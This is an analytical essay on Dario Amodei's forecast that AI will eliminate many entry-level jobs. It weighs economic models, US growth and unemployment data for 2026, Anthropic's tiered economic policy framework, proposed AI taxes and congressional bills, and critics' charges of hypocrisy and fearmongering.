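Nobody in this model is unemployed, however, because wages fall until firms want to employ everyone. The model therefore supports Amodei's claim about growth and inequality better than his claim about unemployment. Unemployment could reach 10 percent only if something stopped wages from falling that far, such as a minimum wage or people refusing jobs that pay a third of what they used to earn. The same technology could then produce mass unemployment in one country and very low pay in another, depending on their laws.

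The growth is not guaranteed either. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages still collapse and growth eventually stops. Flight argues that a limit would come sooner, because demand for computing power would push up its price until people were cheaper than AI for some tasks. Korinek and Suh also expect computing power to be expensive at first, but only until companies have built enough of it.

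The paper at the low end is by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, he uses a result called Hulten's theorem:

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

According to Inc. Russia, Acemoglu thinks that by the end of the 2020s AI will be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks, which make up about 20 percent of the work in the US economy. Because electricity and computers spread slowly, he expects firms to automate only a quarter of those tasks within ten years, or 5 percent of all work. His paper puts the productivity gain at no more than 0.66 percent over the decade, which implies an average cost saving of about 13 percent on the automated tasks. AI would add about 1.5 percent to GDP over ten years, less than GDP normally grows in a single year.

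The papers differ mainly in how much work they assume AI will take over. Acemoglu assumes 5 percent in ten years, while Korinek and Suh assume all of it in five or twenty years in their AGI scenarios. The cost saving matters too. If firms automated the full 20 percent at Acemoglu's saving, productivity would rise by 2.6 percent over the decade, still far too little for Amodei's scenario. If AI did half of all work at half the cost, the gain would be 25 percent. That calculation is doubtful because Hulten's theorem is reliable only for small changes, and it leaves out what drives growth in Korinek and Suh's model, where machines do all the work and more machines mean more output.

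Economists can reach very different forecasts with the same formula. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's forecast with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who put different numbers into his formula.

Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’* reports that Acemoglu stood by his forecast in autumn 2026, though he calls it a "guesstimate". He concedes that AI models have improved faster than he expected, but says firms still have few applications they can easily adopt. His assumption that firms will be slow to use AI has held up much better than his assumption that it will manage only simple office tasks, which looks hard to defend now that AI does research-level mathematics. Korinek and Suh assume that firms can use a machine for any task as soon as it can do it, so their five-year scenario is a poor guide to timing even if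 AI can do the work.

Amodei's scenario falls between those in the two papers, because it needs far more automation than Acemoglu expects but not the automation of every task. Of the scenarios that Anthropic's own economists modeled, only the extreme one resembles his.

### Growth, productivity and unemployment in late 2026

American growth in the third quarter of 2026 almost reached the lower figure Amodei gave at Davos. GDP rose at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, up from 2.2 percent in the second quarter, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). The first estimate was 3.4 percent, and part of the upward revision came from revised software prices. One quarter is weak evidence of a trend, though, and business output outside farming was only 2.3 percent higher than a year earlier.

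Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics will revise that figure on 8 December, probably upwards, because it predates the higher GDP estimate. Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed to the recent improvement. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports that Erik Brynjolfsson argued early in the year that firms were starting to benefit from their earlier investment in AI. Brynjolfsson, who co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI, put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 percent, but the Bureau now puts it at 2.3 percent, down from 3.2 percent in 2024. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, think the pickup probably has causes older than generative AI. They found that most firms were using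 AI lightly or not at all.

The record-low labour share fits Amodei's scenario, but it isn't good evidence for it. The share has been falling for decades, and GDN Online names weaker trade unions and globalisation among the causes.

Unemployment fell from 4.5 percent in November 2025 to 4.0 percent a year later, according to IndustryWeek, whereas Amodei fears it will rise. Okun's law would lead one to expect a fall after fast growth, but the household survey used to calculate the rate implies that about as many people had jobs in November 2026 as a year earlier. IBTimes UK reports that the labour force shrank by about 1.04 million over the year, which economists link to retirements and tighter immigration. If the labour force had stayed the same size, with the same number of people in work, unemployment would have been about 4.6 percent.

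Employers' payroll records look somewhat better, with an average gain of 67,000 jobs a month over the year before November. Either way, the economy grew while adding few workers, and a smaller labour force kept unemployment low. If the labour force starts growing again while hiring stays this weak, unemployment could rise while the economy grows, without AI taking anyone's job.

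## Taxing AI companies to support displaced workers

An economy growing by 5 or 10 percent a year could afford to support people who lost their jobs to AI, but much of the extra income would go to companies and their owners. Since May 2025 Amodei has suggested that governments tax AI companies and redistribute the revenue. He has become more specific about how to spend the money, though his description of the tax has become vaguer.

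### How the proposal changed

Amodei first suggested a *token tax*, a levy on the use of AI models. According to Axios, each time a company made money from someone using its model, perhaps 3 percent of that revenue would go to the government to be "redistributed in some way". Axios gives the figure in its own words rather than quoting him. Amodei added that the tax was obviously not in his economic interest. On Fox News, probably a few days later, he said that "something like taxing AI companies like us" may become necessary "eventually", according to text circulated by ANI, which includes no rate.

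In October 2025 Anthropic published *Preparing for AI's economic impact*, which lists nine kinds of policy, drawn largely from outside economists, without endorsing them. They include taxes on tokens or computing power, which Anthropic wrote deserved serious study even though they would reduce its own revenue and profits.

Amodei's January 2026 essay made a broader case for progressive taxation, either general or aimed at AI companies. He thought extreme inequality justified such a tax on moral grounds, but he also told billionaires that supporting a good version was in their interest, because otherwise they would get a bad one "designed by a mob". He suggested, too, that very rich companies might one day keep paying employees whose work they no longer needed.

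On 10 June 2026, Amodei published "Policy on the AI Exponential" and Anthropic published its Economic Policy Framework. In the essay, Amodei writes that taxes on "relevant companies", or a higher tax on capital gains (profits from selling assets such as shares), could pay for a universal basic income. He thinks this will probably be necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Bloomberg Law reported that he had called on governments to tax AI companies. The headline of Huamani (2026), *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*, went further.

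The framework is more cautious than either report. Anthropic lists levies on tokens, computing power or revenue only as candidates for the most severe of three levels of disruption, gives no rates, and writes that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that level. Token and computing taxes moved there from the middle scenario of the October list within eight months.

### The framework's three levels

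Anthropic uses the unemployment rate as the main trigger because governments measure it regularly and people understand it.

| Unemployment | Main measures | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 percent | Investment accounts for everyone; wage insurance | Tax credits for firms that retain and retrain staff; training grants; easier occupational licensing |
| About 10 percent | Longer unemployment insurance, starting automatically in every state | Monthly payments to people who have used up their benefits or can't find a first job; rules on how fast firms displace workers |
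| Above historical peaks | New taxes and long-term income support, perhaps a basic income | Public investment in work such as teaching and care |

The first-level measures are meant for now, with unemployment at 4 percent, and the second-level measures are for something like a bad recession. At the second level, Anthropic would also support government limits on the pace of displacement, provided they applied to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to the others.

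The third level's threshold is unclear because the framework doesn't specify which peak it means. US unemployment reached 14.8 percent in April 2020 and about 25 percent in 1933. If the 1930s count, even the 20 percent at the top of Amodei's forecast would fall short of the level at which Anthropic would consider an AI tax.

### Wage insurance, and why it misses graduates

*Wage insurance* covers part of the lost pay when someone loses a job and takes a lower-paid one. Suppose an analyst on $90,000 loses her job and finds another at $60,000. A scheme that covers half the gap would pay her $15,000 a year for a limited time. Amodei describes a more generous version that covers the whole gap. He wants to give people a reason to start a new career early, even if it pays less at first.

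The evidence on wage insurance is mixed. By Anthropic's account, a 2024 study by Hyman and colleagues found that wage insurance in the United States got more people into work, and that the government recovered the cost by paying less in unemployment benefits and collecting more income tax. Studies from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. The American scheme served people aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign competition, so its results may not be a good guide to how a 28-year-old consultant would respond. Wage insurance also depends on other jobs being available and the loss of pay being temporary. If AI kept driving wages down, the payments would end while the consultant's pay was still falling.

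A more basic problem is that the scheme might never provide a regular income to the youngest workers in Amodei's forecast, even if he is right about them. A graduate who can't find a first job has no previous salary to insure, and she normally hasn't worked long enough to qualify for unemployment insurance. Her first regular income under the framework would be the monthly payment at the second level, which Anthropic would start when unemployment reached 10 percent. But if half of all white-collar workers under 25 lost their jobs and none found another, unemployment would reach only about 6.7 percent.

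Tax credits that reward firms for keeping their existing staff might even hurt graduates slightly. A proposal in the October list from the think tank American Compass fits the problem better. It would pay employers about $10,000 a year for each formal trainee position they create. Anthropic's framework also includes training grants, though the company describes the evidence on traditional government retraining as mixed and prefers shorter programmes tied to particular employers.

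### Investment accounts

The federal government already puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. Anthropic wants to make these accounts permanent and extend them to more people. Young adults entering work and people in the occupations most exposed to AI would get them first, followed by every adult of working age. Owners could withdraw money to retrain or move. The accounts could also hold shares in AI companies, so owners would gain if those companies did well.

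Anthropic concedes that the accounts would do little for anyone who loses a job soon. If $1,000 grows by 5 percent a year after inflation, it becomes about $1,280 after five years and $2,410 after 18. An account opened today might help a newborn pay for college, but for a junior accountant who loses her job in 2030, it would cover perhaps a couple of weeks' expenses. Anthropic puts the accounts at the first level to give them time to grow.

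### Why tax revenue could lag behind the economy

Governments tax income from work more heavily than income from capital. Suppose workers receive $60 of every $100 and pay 25 percent in tax, while owners receive $40 and pay 15 percent. The government collects $21. If AI moves $10 from workers to owners, it collects $20. If the economy also grows by 10 percent, the government collects $22, which is more than the original $21 but a smaller share of the economy. Anthropic fears that this share will shrink just as more people need support.

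The United States depends heavily on taxing work. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) attributes about three quarters of federal tax revenue to labour, while RAND's *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* puts the share at about two thirds. The top federal rate is 37 percent on wages but 20 percent on dividends and investment gains. Employers also owe a payroll tax of 7.65 percent on wages up to a limit, and nothing comparable on software. The tax system therefore gives firms a small extra reason to automate.

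RAND's researchers estimated how tax revenue would change if AI reduced employment by 10 percent. If the displaced workers found no new jobs and a few AI companies could charge monopoly prices, revenue from labour taxes would fall by 1.5 percent of GDP, while revenue from business taxes would rise by only 0.2 percent of GDP. In an economy of about $30 trillion, that is a net loss of roughly $390 billion a year. If the workers found new jobs and AI companies still charged monopoly prices, total tax revenue would rise.

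RAND is most worried about highly paid staff, because the top tenth of earners pay about a third of all federal revenue. Junior workers pay much less, so a collapse in entry-level hiring would hurt graduates long before it did much damage to the budget.

Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income*, considers the fear exaggerated. In her model, labour's share of income would have to fall from 57 to about 52 percent in one year to stop revenue from growing. To keep revenue flat for ten years, the share would have to fall to about 21 percent. But her test is too easy to pass. The cost of pensions, health care and public salaries grows with the economy, so a government whose revenue stayed flat for ten years would be in serious trouble.

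Faster growth may still outweigh the lighter taxes on capital. *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* (Gordon and Patel) describes a study by the economists Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner in which AI improves the federal budget in every scenario. After three decades, debt is lower by 39 to 49 percent of GDP than it would otherwise be. The reduction is largest when workers lose their jobs to AI and the gains go to the wealthy. Debt still rises in that scenario, but it would end up below today's share of GDP if the government taxed those gains at ordinary income rates. The study weakens the claim that AI will bankrupt the government, but a better budget doesn't by itself get money to the people who lost their jobs.

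### What a 3 percent levy would raise

Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A 3 percent levy on that revenue would raise about $2.4 billion a year. Paying each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States $1,000 a month would cost $3.24 trillion a year, about 1,300 times as much.

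The table shows what the levy would raise if sales were much larger. The $3 trillion figure comes from Amodei's January essay, where he imagines what AI companies, chipmakers and perhaps firms that build on their products might earn in a year.

| Yearly revenue | Raised at 3 percent | Per US adult, per month |
|---|---|---|
| $81 billion (Anthropic now) | $2.4 billion | $0.75 |
| $810 billion (ten companies of that size) | $24 billion | $7.50 |
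| $3 trillion (Amodei's example) | $90 billion | $28 |
| $108 trillion | $3.24 trillion | $1,000 |

The figure in the last row is more than three times the size of the US economy. Even if AI companies earned Amodei's $3 trillion in revenue, paying for the basic income would require taxing that revenue at more than 100 percent. Axios wrote that the token tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advanced as fast as Amodei expects. At 3 percent, raising $1 trillion in a year would require $33 trillion of sales.

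The levy looks more useful if the money goes only to people out of work. At 10 percent unemployment, $90 billion would give each of the roughly 17 million unemployed Americans about $440 a month. Retraining costs less. Trade Adjustment Assistance was a federal programme that retrained and supported workers who had lost jobs to foreign competition. In the October list, Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning propose a similar programme for workers displaced by automation, starting at about $700 million a year. A 3 percent levy on Anthropic alone would raise more than three times that amount.

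A basic income also costs less than it first appears to, because the government can tax it back from people who don't need it. Someone who receives $12,000 and pays $12,000 more in tax costs the government nothing. Amodei argues that fast growth should create the tax base, which is plausible at the growth rates he expects. If a $30 trillion economy grew by 5 percent a year, it would produce about $8 trillion more per year after five years, and the basic income would take two fifths of that increase. At 2 percent growth, it would take the whole increase. But the government would need broad taxes on income, capital or consumption to collect that much. RAND estimates that taxing long-term capital gains like wages would raise at least $100 billion a year, which is about 40 times the levy on Anthropic but only about 3 percent of the basic income's cost.

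One advantage of a revenue tax is that the government can collect it from a company that makes no profit. Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable. But a revenue tax also makes losses bigger. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter. A 3 percent tax on that revenue would have nearly doubled Anthropic's loss if the company hadn't raised its prices.

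A taxed AI company could raise its prices so that customers pay some or all of the tax, and they might recover it from their own customers or staff. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has good evidence on who would end up paying. The $200 million fund is meant to support research on that question and tests of wage insurance, investment accounts, long-term basic income, and apprenticeships for juniors whose routine tasks AI has taken over. Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million. The whole fund equals about one month of revenue from a 3 percent levy on Anthropic's sales.

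### Would a tax on AI use do more harm than good?

A compute tax falls on both a hospital that uses AI to help its doctors and a bank that uses it to replace its clerks. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* objects that AI sometimes replaces workers and sometimes makes them more useful, in ways nobody can predict. Gordon and Patel add that a tax can't both slow AI down and raise a lot of money, since people who use less AI pay less tax.

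A 3 percent levy would do little to protect jobs or to discourage helpful uses of AI. If an AI agent costs $10,000 a year and replaces a junior employee who would be paid $60,000, the levy adds $300. The firm would still choose the agent, and it would probably keep any helpful uses too. Saving the junior's job would take a tax of about 500 percent, which would also eliminate a great deal of useful AI. The levy is therefore better suited to raising money than to protecting jobs.

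Korinek and Lockwood would limit the harm by taxing AI only when a consumer buys it, as with a sales tax. If businesses also paid, the tax would build up along the chain: a software firm would pay it on the AI it used, then a law firm would pay it on its own AI and also pay more for the software. They oppose taxing computing power for now, comparing it to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.)

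But offices are business customers, so exempting businesses would leave untaxed nearly all the AI use that could displace junior staff, along with much of Anthropic's revenue. More than 1,900 customers had each spent at least $1 million with the company in the previous 12 months, according to Financial Express. Tom Steyer, then a candidate for governor of California, proposed the opposite: a tax of a fraction of a cent on each unit of data in large-scale corporate use, with consumers exempt. Economists who mainly want to protect growth will prefer the business exemption, while people who think the companies that automate should pay for the damage will prefer Steyer's tax.

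Defining what to tax is also difficult. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) quotes Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, who doubts that anyone can define what counts as one token. Under a fixed tax per token, a developer could halve its tax by making each token cover twice as much text. Taxing a percentage of revenue avoids this, but a company that sells AI as part of a larger product could claim that most of the price was for the rest of the product.

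### Could AI companies move abroad?

Korinek and Lockwood want countries to coordinate their taxes because AI companies can serve American customers from almost anywhere. A government can reduce the problem by taxing sales where the customer is, so that a company can't lower its tax by moving its headquarters abroad. The October list includes a version of this by the tax expert David Gamage, who would also treat a multinational and its subsidiaries as one company.

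Models that anyone can download are harder to tax. A bank that runs one on its own computers doesn't buy tokens, so no AI company has any revenue to tax. The best of these models are only months behind the leading ones, and a high token tax would make them more attractive. A tax on computing would cover the bank's machines, but Korinek and Lockwood think that tax would do the most harm.

Long objects that higher taxes on capital would leave American firms with less money for research and equipment while China invests heavily. Her argument is stronger against a large rise in capital taxes than against a 3 percent levy, but that does little to support the levy, which is harmless mainly because it is small.

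### Deciding who qualifies, and when

Trade Adjustment Assistance required the government to decide whether trade had cost a group of workers their jobs. This would be much harder with AI. When a bank imports more software and closes a department, officials can examine the imports and the closure. But if the bank doesn't advertise 50 graduate posts because of AI, even the people who would have been hired don't know it.

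Anthropic mostly avoids the problem by tying help to the unemployment rate, whatever the cause. It accepts that broad programmes are simpler but less precise. A laid-off builder and a laid-off analyst would get the same extended benefits. This seems fair to both but makes the programme more expensive.

If aid depends on the unemployment rate, it may come late. Since 1970, a federal programme has extended unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high. Anthropic notes that these extensions often start late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency ones. Anthropic wants the extensions to be automatic and the same in every state. It also cites research on the 2008 recession and the pandemic that found longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work.

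An automatic trigger avoids the months Congress would spend passing a law, but one tied to the unemployment rate can't respond to harm that the rate doesn't capture. Anthropic suggests that governments also watch wages, underemployment, labour's share of income and the number of people who have stopped looking for work, but it doesn't say what level of any of these should trigger help. Adding the hiring rate of people in their early twenties would match the framework better to Amodei's warning, because the American and French data already show a decline in that rate.

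### Rival plans

Members of Congress have proposed taxes that would begin much sooner than Anthropic's third level. In August 2026, Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced the bill closest to Amodei's token tax. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives that bill's rates, and *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (CBS News) describes Senator Mark Kelly's bill.

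| Sponsor | Tax | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Casar, Foushee and Jacobs | 2 percent of the value of tokens or 3 percent of AI revenue, whichever raises more | Jobs in building, infrastructure, child care and elder care |
| Kelly | 5 percent of digital advertising revenue, a tax on AI use, and 50 percent of excess profits | A fund that could pay for retraining, among other things |
| Bernie Sanders | A one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Shares in the companies for the public |
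| Ron Wyden | A new excise tax and fewer tax breaks for data centres | Partly for workers AI displaces |

Casar's rates apply while unemployment is 5 percent or less and increase as unemployment rises. He told the New York Times that he uses two measures to keep companies from gaming the tax, according to TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*. His bill would raise about as much from Anthropic today as Amodei's 3 percent tax, and it would spend the money on creating jobs rather than cash payments. That might suit people who want to work, but a graduate who trained as an accountant may not want a job in construction or elder care.

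Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Wyden's data centre plan would end a rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment at once. Wyden has introduced a separate bill to extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks once unemployment reaches 8.5 percent, somewhat earlier than Anthropic's second level. In April, OpenAI suggested that governments consider higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, or new taxes related to automated labour.

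Sanders's plan differs most from a token tax. The law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz proposed in *Sharing the Algorithm* that AI companies pay a one-time tax in shares. On 18 June, Sanders introduced a bill based on their idea, as LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* recounts. He had recently discussed public ownership with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, according to Huamani. President Trump also said in June that he would talk to AI executives about "giving back something to the public".

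On paper, a public stake is worth far more than a small levy. Fortune put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June, so half of the company would be worth about $480 billion. A 3 percent levy on its current sales would take about 200 years to raise that much. The stake would also grow in value if AI took over more of the economy, without Congress changing any tax rate.

Turning the shares into an income is harder. Half of Anthropic is worth about $1,800 per adult, paid once. If the fund paid out only a 4 percent yearly return, each adult would receive about $6 a month. Selling shares faster would raise more cash but give up future gains. The public would also share the losses if AI companies turned out to be worth less than investors think. Investors who had lost half their stake would want a higher return before backing the next company, in case Congress took shares again.

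### What governments have enacted

As of December 2026, no government appears to have enacted a tax on AI use to support displaced workers. In May, Bloomberg Government reported that nobody had formally introduced AI tax legislation in Congress. By autumn there were several bills, but all those CBS News surveyed were still proposals.

Many countries already tax AI in the way Korinek and Lockwood recommend. About 170 have a value-added tax, a consumption tax that businesses collect at each stage of production. A household in France pays 20 percent on an AI subscription, far more than Amodei's 3 percent, while a company can normally reclaim the tax. The revenue goes into the general budget. The United States has no federal value-added tax.

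The bipartisan American bills are more modest. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, want large companies and federal agencies to report layoffs related to AI. Another bipartisan group of senators wants better federal tracking of such layoffs and a study of rapid retraining.

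## The criticism that Amodei builds the technology he warns about

Amodei runs one of the companies he wants governments to tax, and since May 2025 critics have asked why anyone should trust his warning. Some think it is advertising. Others call him a hypocrite for continuing to develop AI, accuse him of frightening people, or doubt that he knows enough about labour markets to make the forecast. Answering one of these complaints may not answer the others, because each depends on different evidence.

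### The warning as advertising

Within days of the Axios interview, CNN's Nightcap newsletter accused Amodei of marketing, writing that he was "also a salesman". It argued that if the head of a soda company announced that soda-making technology would ruin the economy, people would think he was lying or detached from reality. It also pointed out that Amodei had cited no research for the 50 percent figure, and that Anthropic had released a major new model days earlier.

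The timing proves little, since Anthropic releases new models so often that many of his interviews will fall near a release. The soda comparison makes the warning look less like advertising than it is. Product warnings usually concern harm to the customer, but Amodei's concerns harm to the customer's staff, and the customer may gain. A bank with 100 junior analysts on $100,000 each could take the forecast to mean that AI may soon save it half their salaries, or $5 million a year.

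Amodei told Axios that AI producers have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". He accepted that it was strange to warn people about his own technology, but said sceptics should ask themselves, "what if they're right?" That possibility is a good reason to prepare for a serious risk, even an unlikely one. But he gave no probability, so it's hard to say how much preparation the risk deserves.

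He also says that other executives share his fears in private, and Axios reported hearing the same from leaders of other AI companies. This makes it less likely that he invented the fear for publicity, but it isn't independent evidence for the forecast, because those executives sell AI too. Employers' plans are better evidence. Axios had spoken to scores of chief executives and reported that all of them were trying to work out when AI could replace staff. Before it approves a post, Axios itself asks managers to explain why AI won't be doing the job.

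### What Anthropic gains and loses from fear

Fear of AI could also lead to regulation that helps Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) quotes a spokesperson for the chipmaker Nvidia who accused Amodei of lobbying for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors. For example, a compulsory safety test that cost $10 million would barely affect Anthropic but would take half the revenue of a start-up that brings in $20 million.

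Amodei's June 2026 proposal for compulsory tests covers only models above a certain level of computing power. Most start-ups would be exempt, but a competitor large enough to threaten Anthropic might not be. The accusation applies less to his warning about jobs, because the tests cover other dangers and a tax on revenue would take the same share from large and small companies.

Fear can also cost Anthropic money. In October 2026 the company filed to sell shares to the public. In the filing, Anthropic writes that AI may bring economic disruption "greater in magnitude" than earlier technologies did, and lists taxes aimed at AI among the risks to its business, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic also describes the disruption as similar to what has happened before. That is a milder claim than Amodei made in his January essay,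 where he argued that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can replace human labour so generally.

Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic also fears a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if another company's AI causes the accident that triggers them. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the listed risks include Amodei's reputation. The company also warns investors that its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation".

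That last quotation comes from Chakravorti (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, objects that the filing presents job displacement only as a risk to Anthropic, not to the people displaced. He wants the company to publish a second document on the risks to everyone else. The omission is not surprising, since a share prospectus exists to inform investors, but it makes the filing a poor guide to how many jobs Anthropic expects AI to eliminate.

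The filing is also weak evidence of how much the company fears a backlash. Companies going public commonly list many risks, an expert on such offerings told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Investors expected Anthropic to be worth more than $1 trillion, and that value depends on more people using a technology the company calls dangerous.

Amodei said a token tax was obviously not in his economic interest. That is true of the tax alone, but his warnings might offset its cost by persuading more companies to try Claude. If Anthropic keeps 50 cents of each dollar of sales after computing costs, a 3 percent levy would reduce that to 47 cents, and sales would have to rise by about 6 percent to make up the difference. Nobody seems to have measured whether his warnings increase sales that much.

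A harsher response would cost Anthropic much more. Bernie Sanders's bill would take half of the company, and no plausible rise in sales would make up for that. An executive who only wanted to sell AI would do better to say that it can do junior work without mentioning taxes on the companies that make it.

### Why he doesn't stop

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, accused AI companies of hypocrisy in *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, a New York Times essay of June 2026. He uses "doom trolling" to mean warning that a product may do terrible harm while continuing to build it. He imagines Ford announcing that its trucks might burst into flames and that the company could do nothing about it. He argues that if AI companies believe their warnings, they should stop work at once and lobby to make the others stop, and that if they don't, they are profiting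 from the anxiety of millions of people.

Newport was responding mainly to an Anthropic report on AI that might escape human control, and his argument is stronger for that danger than for unemployment, because governments can support people who lose their jobs but nothing can make up for human extinction. Few people would say the first tractor makers should have stopped because ploughmen would lose their work. Someone can expect AI to eliminate many jobs and still build it without contradiction, if the benefits are large enough and the people who lose out get help.

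Amodei thinks AI's benefits are large enough to justify building it. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in July 2025 that his father had died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50 percent to about 95 percent within three or four years. In his view, delaying AI would also lead to deaths. He said he gets "very angry" when people call him a doomer. In June 2026 he wrote that he warns about jobs so that governments and companies have time to adapt.

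This is a reasonable answer to Newport, but it depends on displaced workers getting help. Amodei can't promise that, and Anthropic is selling the technology before governments have set up support for them.

### "Even if all six companies stopped"

His other defence is that stopping would achieve nothing. "Even if all six companies stopped, then China would beat us," he said on Fox, in remarks carried by Asianet Newsable. He had earlier compared AI development to a train, telling Axios that nobody could stop it but that people could steer it "10 degrees" in another direction.

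Amodei is probably right that other American companies would take Anthropic's customers if it stopped alone. But he also says in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that leading the industry lets Anthropic "pull the ecosystem along", and that rivals copy its safety work. If so, they may also respond to its pace, and a faster Anthropic would then mean a faster industry. He could reply that a company has this influence only while it leads. That would be a reason to stay in the race, but it would also mean that Anthropic's actions affect its rivals.

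Stopping could also be worthwhile even if it only delayed the loss of junior jobs. A one-year delay could let one more class of graduates start their careers. In his June essay, Amodei himself wants policy to gain time by "slowing down job loss".

The claim about China assumes that Chinese developers would keep nearly the same pace whatever the United States did. Yet Amodei credits American limits on chip exports with much of the US lead and wants to tighten them. The better those limits work, the more American companies can slow down without losing the lead. But the best Chinese models are only months behind, so American companies would probably lose the lead if they alone paused for long.

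How employers use AI matters more for jobs than who builds the best AI. A Chinese model can't replace a junior lawyer in Chicago unless an American firm decides to use it, and the US government can regulate that firm whether or not China agrees. The argument about China is much stronger for weapons, because a rival's AI can do harm without anyone in America adopting it. The argument also applies somewhat to exporters, which may lose orders to foreign firms that automate faster, but very little to a law firm whose clients are all nearby.

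Even if Amodei is right about his rivals, the argument supports common rules more than it supports racing. Suppose Anthropic has one rival and scores each outcome out of 10, based on both its own profits and the harm to workers.

| | Rival continues | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic continues | 4 | 10 |
| Anthropic slows down | 1 | 7 |

Whatever the rival does, Anthropic scores 3 points more by continuing. If the rival thinks the same way, both continue and score 4, although both would score 7 if they slowed down together. A government could change this by imposing a penalty worth 5 points on any company that continues. A company would then score −1 by continuing and 1 by slowing down if its rival continued, or 5 and 7 if its rival slowed down, so both would slow down. A company that races only because its rivals do should welcome such a penalty, so one that opposes it probably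 wants to race anyway.

Amodei passes this test for some dangers. He wants outside experts to test the most powerful models and the government to have the power to block their release. But he would limit that power to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. The government couldn't block a model for threatening half of all junior office jobs.

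Anthropic's economic framework comes closer to a common rule on jobs, because it backs government limits on the pace of displacement in a severe downturn. By asking for limits on every firm, the company accepts that one firm can't slow down alone and that a government can slow them all. The limits would restrict employers that use AI, not the companies that develop it, so Anthropic wouldn't have to stop building anything. They would also start only when unemployment had reached about 10 percent, the bottom of Amodei's forecast range, after much of the damage had been done.

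Newport rejects the argument about China on moral grounds, because another country's wrongdoing doesn't give a company the right to do the same. He points out that the American biotechnology industry lobbied for limits on human cloning rather than rushing to clone humans before China could. The example shows that an industry can ask for restraint, but human cloning had few obvious customers, and a product that already earns billions of dollars is much harder to give up.

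According to the summary of *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), a Bloomberg film, Amodei identifies with Leo Szilard rather than Robert Oppenheimer. Szilard, a physicist, pressed the United States to build an atomic bomb before Germany did, and later petitioned against using it on Japan without warning. Germany turned out to be far from having a bomb. Amodei has better reason to think his rivals are close, but Szilard's case shows how fear of a rival can keep people building something they might otherwise not have built.

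### Do the warnings harm students and workers?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who used to run AI research at Meta, called the job warnings "extremely destructive" in May 2026. He said that a small proportion of high-school students were depressed because they had read that AI would take their jobs and perhaps cause human extinction, according to Angelo (2026) in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*. He advised them to go to college anyway. Ma (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’* that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, calls the prediction of losing half of entry-level jobs "ridiculous" and fears it will scare graduates away from software engineering when the country may need more engineers than ever.

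There is little evidence that warnings like Amodei's cause harm, and Angelo notes that there is no research on how they affect high-school students. In a Gallup poll, 31 percent of people aged 14 to 29 said AI made them anxious or angry, up from 22 percent a year earlier. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen* (2026) reports that 70 percent of Americans expect AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56 percent. Amodei's interviews may have contributed to both increases, but so may news of layoffs or having a friend who can't find work.

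Amodei told Axios that workers are "already a little bit better off" if someone has warned them. That depends on whether they can act on the warning. Congress can prepare unemployment insurance, but it is less clear what an 18-year-old should do. By Amodei's own account, AI will affect finance, law, consulting and software at the same time, so changing degrees may not help. She loses a good career if she gives up on software and he is wrong, but if he is right and she ignores him, she may spend four years and a lot of money training for a job that no longer exists.

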